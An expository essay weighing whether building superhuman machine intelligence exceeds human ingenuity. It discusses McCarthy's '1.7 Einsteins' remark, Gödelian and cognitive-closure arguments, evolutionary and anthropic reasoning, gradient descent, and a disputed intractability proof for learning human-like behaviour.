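# Could building superhuman machine intelligence be too hard for humans? The limits of ingenuity and the record of past breakthroughs

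## What the objection claims

A superhuman machine intelligence is a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree about when or whether anyone will build one, partly because they disagree about the abilities of the people who would have to design it. The difficulty objection holds that superhuman machine intelligence, even if it is possible, is too hard for humans to build. In the best-known version of the objection, building it requires ideas of a kind that only a few people in a century have had, and more staff or money will not produce those ideas any sooner. The usual reply is that experts have often called a goal hopeless shortly before somebody reached it, as some did with powered flight and nuclear energy.

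Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a human. Writers differ over where to set these thresholds. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a stricter test than "nearly all"; Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes it in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. All these definitions concern what a machine can do, not whether it is conscious. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, explains that this suits forecasters because risks and benefits depend mostly on what machines can do, and capabilities are probably easier to forecast than methods. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy*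 (2024), the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that launched the field, also set the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

### Impossible, too hard, or too expensive

Someone who says that nobody will build superhuman machine intelligence may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

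The impossibility claim is that no machine could have such intelligence, whoever designed it and however long they took. The Los Angeles Times reported in *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011) that many leading theorists thought even a computer with human intelligence and common sense was impossible. McCarthy, a computer scientist, had started from the opposite view. His Dartmouth proposal, which Stanford News (2011) quotes, rested on the conjecture that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence. Eighteen years later, in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1973) explained that he believed this because intelligence is a mechanism and "it is possible to understand and implement on a computer any mechanism". He admitted that the evidence had hardly changed in twenty years.

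Someone who raises the difficulty objection can accept that intelligence is a mechanism and still doubt that humans are able to understand every mechanism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came close to this position at a panel discussion in 1961, in remarks that Muehlhauser reprints. Shannon reasoned that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation may run far slower than the brain, and somebody must first describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job, and that its design might be "very difficult for humans to invent". He was less worried about hardware, because he thought the components would probably be available if someone solved the theoretical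 problem within a few years.

The strong version of the objection claims that no human could ever have the necessary ideas, and the weak version claims that some people could but they are rare. Anyone who says the field needs an Einstein must mean the weak version, since Einstein was human. The weak version implies only a delay. If the field needs two ideas and each takes about a century to arrive, the wait is about two hundred years. *The Myth of AI* instead attributes the scarcity to institutions. It argues that large funders such as the US Department of Defense had bureaucratised science by the middle of the twentieth century, and that big-money research is short of the ideas AI needs. Funding reform might fix that kind of scarcity, but it could not produce geniuses on demand.

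The resources claim is that humans could build the machine, but not with the time and money they will in fact spend. This claim always depends on an estimate of what the machine would require, even if the estimate is unstated. In 1962, Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. A critic could have replied that the true cost was a thousand times higher and that nobody would pay it, without taking any view on whether humans were clever enough to build the machine. No such machine had been built by the end of 1978. A missed date of this kind counts against the forecaster's schedule and budget, but it is weak evidence that humans cannot do the job, and it hardly bears on whether a machine could be intelligent.

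### McCarthy's note and the 1.7 Einsteins

The classic statement of the difficulty objection comes from McCarthy, although he stopped well short of its conclusion. He had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was directing Stanford's AI laboratory when he drafted the statement in notes dated 30 December 1972. The notes were meant to justify continued support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

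McCarthy (1972) described the goal as programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans, which nobody was close to achieving. Machines already did much better than people at tasks that needed only mechanisms researchers understood, but for chess and mathematical theorems the known mechanisms worked only to a limited extent. Reaching the goal therefore required mechanisms that nobody understood, and McCarthy thought researchers had not even fully identified the main problems. He considered it clear that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one". The work after that might take only a few years, or it might need many further discoveries in succession. So the most anyone could say was that human-level intelligence would take between five and five hundred years.

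A need for genius widens the range of possible dates, but it makes them later only if genius will also be slow to come, which McCarthy did not claim. He also did not say how the probability is spread over his range of 5 to 500 years, and the median date depends heavily on that. If every year in the range is equally likely, the median is about 250 years out, around 2225. If a wait of 5 to 50 years is as likely as one of 50 to 500, the median is 50 years, or about 2022.

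McCarthy (1972) had given the same range eight months before the note, in a letter to Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher. He had no grant to defend in that letter, which makes it harder to discount the range as a way to seek funding without promising results by a particular date. He was also more tentative in the letter, writing that a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's "may be required". In neither document did he give a reason for expecting genius rather than a long run of ordinary good work, and in the 1973 memorandum he offered a different diagnosis. Theory had moved slowly, he wrote, mainly because wrong ideas about method had kept people from working on the right problems. Ordinary researchers can correct that by changing direction.

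McCarthy also wrote in the letter that a machine equal to a man would become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computer, so for him AGI and superhuman machine intelligence were nearly the same target. He described two ways to get there. Researchers could understand intelligence and program it, which he recommended and thought most likely to succeed, or they could build a system that improves itself without any human understanding the improvements, which he thought might be dangerous. The claim that a Newton is needed fits the first approach better, and anyone who believes the second can work has less reason to accept it.

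The quip about Einsteins came later. The earliest version that Muehlhauser could find is in a 1977 article, which quotes McCarthy as saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He added that "you want the Einsteins first", and repeated the range of five to 500 years. The 1977 wording is preferable to other versions, which are less well sourced. In the New York Times obituary, Markoff (2011) gives the figures as 1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources, and does not date the remark. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, dates the remark to 1978 without a source, and describes McCarthy as speaking in resignation.

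The resigned reading is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's own papers, which give the same range alongside a firm belief that the goal was reachable. But he had certainly become more cautious. Markoff recalls that the Stanford laboratory began in the 1960s with the aim of building a working artificial intelligence within a decade. Muehlhauser, who found no use of the five-to-500 line before 1977, was unsure when McCarthy became more cautious, but the letter to Michie shows that he had done so by April 1972. The serious point of the joke is that money on the scale of the Manhattan Project would help only after somebody had the ideas.

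### The reply from history

Those who reject the objection point out that experts have a poor record of saying what cannot be done. If experts have often called a goal hopeless shortly before someone reached it, we have little reason to expect failure just because some experts call superhuman machine intelligence hopeless. Shannon made a version of this argument in 1963, two years after his remarks on how hard the invention might be. He wrote that people extrapolate along straight lines, while technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they cannot foresee sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as too fanciful.

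The argument challenges a piece of testimony. It gives no positive reason to think that anyone will succeed, and it doesn't rebut a critic who has an actual argument rather than a hunch. It also applies to optimistic forecasts, since Good's predicted date of 1978 and the Stanford laboratory's estimate of a decade were expert judgements too, and both were wrong.

### Inability and choice

People may also fail to build something because they decide not to. In his letter to Michie, McCarthy wrote that someone might propose that scientists refrain from using AI to make discoveries, just as mountaineers don't consider landing on the summit by helicopter. He rejected the idea because humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help. If a company stopped training its most capable systems because it feared what they might do, superhuman AI could arrive later than forecast,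 but that delay would not be evidence that building it exceeds human ability.

Sometimes the two are hard to distinguish. In the early 1970s the British government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, on the basis of a report by the mathematician James Lighthill. That was a choice, but a funder who withdraws support because the goal looks too hard also removes the means of finding out whether it is. Belief in the objection can therefore contribute to the slow progress that people later cite as evidence for it.

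### What evidence can show about an unfinished task

Researchers do not agree that anyone has built AGI, let alone something superhuman, so all the evidence is indirect. Surveys are the easiest kind to collect. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the earliest known survey on the question, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong, since the 20 years ended in the early 1990s with no such machine. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions and found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Surveys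 can show what informed people believe and how far they disagree, but they have been little help in predicting when such machines will arrive.

Counting past cases avoids relying on anyone's opinion of the future. It requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to estimate its chances, such as large engineering projects with government funding. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. If engineers completed 20 of 50 such projects, the base rate of completion is 40 per cent. Choosing the class is difficult. One can treat AI as another large engineering project or, as McCarthy preferred, as another attempt to understand a natural mechanism, like genetics. The two classes may have very different base rates, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

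Counts can also suffer from selection bias, which occurs when cases enter a sample because of how they turned out. For example, a list of experts who dismissed flight leaves out everyone who correctly dismissed perpetual motion. This is the obvious weakness of the reply from history. Collections of AI forecasts have a related problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that public predictions also tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

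A case history provides detail rather than numbers. It can establish what the doubters knew, what reasons they gave, and whether the missing piece was an idea, a material or a budget. The main danger is hindsight. *AI prediction case study 1* warns that people readily convince themselves that past events could not have gone otherwise. The choice of case also matters. McCarthy (1982) defended 25 years of slow work on common-sense knowledge by observing that a century separated Mendel from the genetic code, and that geologists did not return to Wegener's 1910 theory of continental drift until the 1960s. Both examples show that a long stall can end, but McCarthy already knew how they had ended when he chose them.

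Measurement can show how fast a field is progressing and how much effort each step takes. Predicting when the field will reach its goal also requires knowing how far it has left to go. McCarthy said in 1972, when the main problems were still unidentified, that he did not know this.

Only theory could settle the question in advance. A sound proof that no machine can have general intelligence would make every survey and count irrelevant. The human brain is evidence against such a proof, because it shows that a physical object can have general intelligence. However, the brain doesn't show that superhuman intelligence is possible, and it arose through billions of years of evolution, without design or understanding. It is therefore better evidence for the route that McCarthy thought dangerous than for the one he recommended.

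## Can a mind build something more intelligent than itself?

People have been writing programs that outperform them at narrow tasks since the 1950s. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned draughts from practice until it played better than he did, and programmers have long been unable to beat their own chess programs. The strong version of the difficulty objection therefore needs a reason why general intelligence should be different. One possible reason is that the human mind cannot form the concepts the job requires. Another is that no mind can fully verify a machine as capable as itself. Either would be a serious obstacle if the builder had to understand the finished machine, but it is not obvious that this is necessary.

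### Problems and mysteries

A monkey can grasp things that a rat never will, but it presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. He sees no reason to expect humans to be the first animals without such limits. He cites a similar distinction by the linguist Noam Chomsky between "problems", which people have the mental capacity to solve, and "mysteries", which they will never be able to solve.

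Being able to state a question doesn't show that one can answer it. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It would notice many things about the physical world that needed explaining but would never understand them, because the explanations involve atoms, which it can't perceive and so can't think of. AI researchers might likewise have a clear goal but be unable to form the ideas needed to reach it.

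McGinn's own example of closure is consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that humans will never grasp which one. Even if he is right, this hardly matters here, because superhuman machine intelligence is defined by how well a machine performs. In a footnote, McGinn mentions a more relevant suggestion from Chomsky, that humans may be unable to understand the causes of their own behaviour. If so, nobody could write down the rules by which a person decides what to say next, and anyone who tried to program intelligence rule by rule would fail.

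The evidence for closure is thin, though. McGinn describes the long failure to explain consciousness as "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and he allows that an "Einstein-like genius" may simply not have turned up yet, in which case the problem would require a rare mind but would not be closed to humans. He also reports that John Locke expected humans never to reach the true science of matter, and concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the thesis fits intellectual history badly and is, as McGinn acknowledges, more an intuition than an argument.

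*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives a reply that is more useful for engineering. People may be able to state and use a theory even if they can't grasp it intuitively. Physicists still argue over what quantum mechanics means, but engineers have used it to design lasers and transistors. That sort of understanding could be enough to build an intelligent machine.

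The physicist David Deutsch rejects closure altogether. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can in time explain anything that has an explanation. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, and a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation. On his view, explaining minds can differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines. Since no mind can be more than universal, the series from rat to monkey to human would stop with us.

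The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from computing to explaining. A clerk who worked through a Go program by hand would produce excellent moves without knowing why they were good. Deutsch must also claim that people can come up with every explanation they could follow. His main support for this is the success of science so far, and he also objects that a realm closed to explanation would be no different from the supernatural. "In time" also sets no deadline. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that AGI might be just one idea away, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. So he rejects the strong version of the difficulty objection but holds a view close to McCarthy's, that the field was waiting for a stroke of genius.

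### What Gödel's theorems forbid

The argument about proof goes back to a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel at Brown University. He claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems" (quoted in Barcsák 2025, *The Ethics of Logic*). Such problems are questions about whole-number solutions to equations, and an absolutely unsolvable one is a question no human could ever settle.

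Koellner (2018) sets out the reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* using three collections of mathematical statements. T contains the true statements, K those an idealised human mind could prove, and F those a particular machine can prove. The idealised mind has unlimited time and proves only truths, so everything in K is also in T. If K and F are the same for some machine, then that machine also proves only truths and never contradicts itself. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. That truth lies outside F and therefore outside K, so no human could ever prove it. If K instead differs from F for every machine, then no machine matches the mind.

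Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose thought they could, and Koellner argues that both overlooked the reason for Gödel's caution. Avron (2020) doubts that there is any consensus behind the disjunction and lists three papers critical of it in a single volume, one of them by Koellner. The disjunction also concerns an idealised mind that never tires or makes mistakes, so it has little direct bearing on working engineers.

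In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest lesson from Gödel's theorems, that if a mathematician is a machine, she may be unable to prove which one. The theorems allow that she is a machine, or at least that some machine can prove everything she can. But they rule out her taking that machine's program and proving both that it can handle arithmetic and that she can prove everything it can. If she could, she would have a proof that the machine is consistent, because she proves only truths. The machine can prove whatever she can, so it would have the same proof. But by Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

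The restriction applies only to proof. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, notes that she could still have very good inductive evidence that she is a particular machine, and that Gödel made essentially this point in 1951. Similarly, if a machine can prove everything its builder can and more, the builder cannot prove it consistent, since the machine could then prove its own consistency too. This doesn't prevent the builder from making the machine, because nobody has to prove a program consistent before running it.

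The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker argued in *Infinity and the Mind* (1982) that a program equivalent to a human being would be so complicated that no person could describe it in a lifetime. He withdrew the claim in a 2005 preface because he had thought of a short description. His procedure starts with a million random programs, tests them on quizzes about a fixed set of books and films and on a list of games, replaces the worst with mutations and combinations of the best, and continues for a billion generations. If the random choices come from a fixed formula, these instructions specify exactly one program. That program might be a neural network with 100 trillion finely adjusted numbers, which no human could take in.

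Rucker compares the machine's owner to someone who has trusted a housemate's sanity for fifteen years, until one day the housemate starts talking nonsense. The trust was reasonable, but it was not based on proof. Whether Rucker's method would work is a separate question. He thinks it would because humans themselves evolved from humble beginnings.

### Building without understanding

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in lectures in the late 1940s that a machine can build another machine more complicated than itself. This contradicts an old intuition, supported by examples such as machine tools, which are more complicated than the parts they make. His design combines a constructor that builds any machine from its description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two and attaches the copied description to the new machine. The assembly reproduces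 itself when given its own description. If that description also includes an extra device, the offspring has more parts than the parent and can pass them on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones.

This refutes the intuition as a general law. But a more complex machine is not necessarily more intelligent, and von Neumann's constructor can build only what it is given a description of. The difficulty objection can be restated as a doubt that humans will ever find the right description.

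In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing guessed that a program able to pass for human in conversation might take up about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educating it with rewards and punishments. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. He expected that the machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

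Developers today mostly rely on gradient descent, a method that leaves little of the result for anyone to design. A simple model might have a single adjustable number, w, by which it multiplies its input. In the training example, an input of 2 should give an output of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and squaring the error gives a penalty of 16. Calculus gives the slope of the penalty as w changes, which is −16 here, so raising w slightly lowers the penalty. The program moves w against the slope by a small fraction of it, say one twentieth, which brings w to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the penalty 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the penalty to about 2.07. Further steps can bring w as close to 3 as needed, without a programmer specifying that the model should multiply by three.

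A large language model works on the same principle with billions of these numbers, or weights, which start out random. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each possible next word. The less probability the model gave to the word that came next, the larger the penalty. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute the slope for every weight at once, and the program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can continue sentences, translate and write code. Engineers did not choose any of the individual weights and could not say what most of them do.

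This method might therefore work even if the rules of human thought are a mystery in Chomsky's sense, because nobody has to write them down. That removes much of the force of the argument from closure. But people still have to choose the form of the network, the examples and the penalty, and choosing well has taken a good deal of ingenuity. Lowering the penalty on a given set of examples also isn't guaranteed to produce general intelligence. A penalty for failing to predict human text mostly rewards a model for matching what people write. To build a model that surpasses people, developers need a score that human ability doesn't cap, such as one for winning a game or producing a proof that a checking program accepts. If the field does need a breakthrough on the scale of Einstein's, it may be working out what to score.

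### The evolutionary argument

The main reason to expect such a search to succeed is that natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers base on this fact. They argue that engineers have foresight and already do better than natural selection in some areas, so they can probably produce human-level intelligence too, before long. Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

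In one version of the argument, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power this would take from the number of neurons to be simulated. There are about 10^19 insects. Assuming each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each neuron has to be. (Multiplying the inputs they list gives a low end nearer 10^34.) The best supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16, and another century of improvement at the usual rate would not have closed the gap.

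The estimate is an upper bound, since most natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Gradient descent avoids some of the waste by computing which way to change every weight, whereas evolution has to try variants and see which survive. Nobody knows how much computation this saves in producing general intelligence.

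The other version of the argument does not rely on any claim about computing power. It treats our evolution as evidence that the problem is not very hard. This works only if intelligence was fairly easy to evolve and whatever is fairly easy for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that optimism about the engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Anyone who raises the difficulty objection disputes that optimism, so the argument alone cannot refute them.

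The claim that intelligence was easy to evolve also has a problem. Suppose there are a trillion planets with life. If intelligence arises on one in ten of them, 100 billion planets end up with observers. If it arises on one in ten billion, only 100 do. In either case, all the observers find that intelligence arose on their own planet. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore still think so after learning that intelligence evolved on her planet, since the probability of that observation is 1 on both hypotheses. Because of this observation selection effect, our existence alone may be no evidence of how lucky evolution had to be.

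This conclusion is tentative because philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The analysis just given follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers of their kind. A rival view adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Someone who wakes in one of these rooms without seeing its number should think heads and tails equally likely under the Self-Sampling Assumption. If she adds the Self-Indication Assumption, she should think tails a hundred times likelier, because tails creates a hundred times as many people in her position.

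Applied to the planets, the Self-Indication Assumption favours easy intelligence by 100 billion to 100, or a billion to one. That would rescue the evolutionary argument, but the same rule requires anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. People who do object have to look for evidence unaffected by the selection effect.

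### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Other animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that intelligence arose among their own ancestors, but nothing guarantees that they will find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. If evolving from a worm's nervous system to a crow's had required extraordinary luck, we would not expect several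 lineages to have made comparable advances.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the origin of neurons was a fluke, because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor. No animal outside our own line has reached human-level intelligence, but that is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there may take over the niche, and humans have outlasted every other hominid. Octopus or crow brains may also work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves relatively easily, the step up from chimps and crows is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend.

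The timing of human evolution narrows the possibilities further. Suppose that evolution had to pass through several hard steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet's habitable life. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. If the Earth can support life for another 1.1 billion years, as one estimate suggests, humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. Among planets that complete all the steps while habitable, the share that do so by that point is 0.8^n. That share is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven, which matches a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson, and about one in five billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and by similar reasoning at most one of them falls in the six million years since our ancestors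 split from those of chimpanzees.

Even if only a few steps are hard, they can be very hard. Hanson imagines burglars who each have one hour to pick five locks, and we hear only about those who succeed. For them, even a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will have opened within a fraction of the hour, and nobody could identify it from the times. The physicist Brandon Carter used similar reasoning to argue that intelligence is probably rare. He saw no reason to expect the time intelligence typically takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared sooner, so it is probably much longer.

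Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record moderately supports the argument for AI on the Self-Sampling Assumption and strongly supports it on the Self-Indication Assumption. The moderate reading seems safer to rely on. On that reading, general intelligence is unlikely to depend on hundreds of separate lucky inventions, each of which engineers would have to rediscover. It could still depend on one or two, so the evolutionary record doesn't refute critics who say that AI is waiting for one or two great ideas.

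### Only just clever enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Evolution changes brains over millions of years, while a civilisation can go from the first farms to computers in about ten thousand. The first species intelligent enough to start one will therefore develop advanced machines before it evolves much greater intelligence.

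If humans have barely enough intelligence for technology, it would be a coincidence if we also had enough for the hardest technological problem of all, which supports the view that superhuman AI is too hard for us. But the same suggestion implies that intelligence could go far beyond ours, because the human level would be just where evolution happened to be when civilisation began. Machines also need not fit inside a skull or run on the energy of a few meals. This makes it more likely that superhuman intelligence is possible, which the existence of the human brain does not prove by itself. Whether we could build it is a separate question, and the intelligence needed to start a civilisation is a poor guide to what that civilisation can do later. People with much the same brains as the first farmers have built nuclear reactors, because they could write things down and divide the work.

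Even if present humans fall short, their descendants may succeed. McGinn limited his claim to what the human species can know "at this stage of its evolutionary development", and people could change that stage deliberately. Bostrom discusses choosing among embryos by their genes, and estimates that picking the best of ten would add up to about 11.5 IQ points, assuming much better genetic prediction than anyone had at the time. The number of people with extremely high scores matters more here than the average. On a normal curve, about one person in 32,000 scores 160 or more. If everyone's score rose by 11.5 points, about one in 1,600 would, roughly twenty times as many. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 points, but even that gain, if everyone had it, would double the number of people scoring 160 or more.

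People with very high IQs may not be the ones who have the great ideas, and many parents would have to choose embryo selection for the arithmetic to apply. It would also be slow, since an embryo chosen today would not be doing research for about 25 years. But a delay of a generation or two does little to support the claim that humans will never build superhuman machine intelligence.

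## Attempted proofs that general intelligence cannot be engineered

Some researchers go beyond doubting human ability and argue that engineering general intelligence is impossible. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists say they have proved that training a machine to behave like a human would take an infeasible amount of computation. An entrepreneur and a philosopher argue that nobody can have the mathematics that general intelligence would require. If either argument were a sound proof, there would be no point in asking how many researchers of Einstein's ability the field needs. Neither is, although both contain correct results about what learning from data can guarantee.

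### Learning to act like a human

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if no such method exists, for example if the fastest method takes 2^n steps. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer performing a trillion steps a second 40 billion years. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of puzzles, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

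*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims that building a human-like machine by learning from data is intractable in this sense. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human must exist. Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find such a program or a rough approximation of it.

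In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour b is a member of a fixed set B. For each situation, a subset B_s contains the behaviours that a human might show. The examples are pairs (s, b) from a distribution D. Given a way to sample from D and a limit K on the length of the program, Ingenia must find a program for an algorithm A such that, for situations sampled from D,

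Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score an algorithm would get by picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The search for A only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be very small, provided that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some constant d. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and four are human-like, so that random choice scores 25 per cent. If n is 100 and d is 2, Ingenia needs a program that acts like a human 25.01 per cent of the time, and her search for one may fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. If even this is intractable, building a machine that nearly always acts like a human must be intractable too.

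### The Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string x of n binary digits and a single digit y. Either some short, fast program always computes y correctly from x, or no short program does better than guessing, except by a margin that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. The solver knows that one of these is true and has to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that the puzzle is intractable, even though the two possibilities are so far apart.

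They then show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve the puzzle. The solver gives the method her pairs, with each x as a situation and each y as the matching behaviour. The method returns a program, which she tests on, say, 10,000 new pairs. Guessing would get about 5,000 right, give or take 50, so a score of 5,500 would be overwhelming evidence that the perfect program exists. Even if the method succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, running it 500 times and keeping the best result gives her a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. If no short program beats guessing, every program she gets back will score close to 5,000. Either way she learns the answer, and every step is fast. Since the puzzle has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning can't have one either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

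They conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests. They add that engineers cannot avoid the problem by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately, because if the parts were easy to build and combine, the whole would be easy to build too.

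If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would constrain any builder with a limited amount of computation. A team of geniuses would be no better off than Ingenia, who already has perfect data and a free choice of methods. The theorem therefore resembles the claim that a machine could exist but nobody will ever have the resources to find it, rather than a claim about human ingenuity.

### A distribution that changes its meaning

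Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D to mean two different things. They introduce D in AI-by-Learning as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof needs D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any such source, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those pairs without contradiction. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can follow, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

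An example shows why this doesn't settle whether human behaviour is hard to learn. Suppose each situation is a string of 100 binary digits, and the correct behaviour is to copy one of them, perhaps the 37th. There are 100 such rules. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so twenty examples almost always leave only the right one. Now suppose the correct behaviour is to scramble the string using a good cipher and a secret key of 100 binary digits, and to output the first digit of the result. The program for this is also short and fast. But as far as cryptographers know, nobody without the key can do much better than guess unless they try some 10^30 keys, which would take the trillion-step computer at least 40 billion years. A method that could learn every short, fast rule would have to break the cipher, so there is probably no such method, even though some of these rules,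 like the copying rule, are easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn in the way the cipher is, and they haven't done so.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would apply unchanged if the pairs were photographs and labels from ImageNet, a large picture collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even apply to telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fall short even of the low standard in their theorem, but a language model picks a plausible next word far more often than a random draw from the dictionary would. Demanding tests do find large differences between these systems and people, but a system can differ greatly from people and still do much better than chance.

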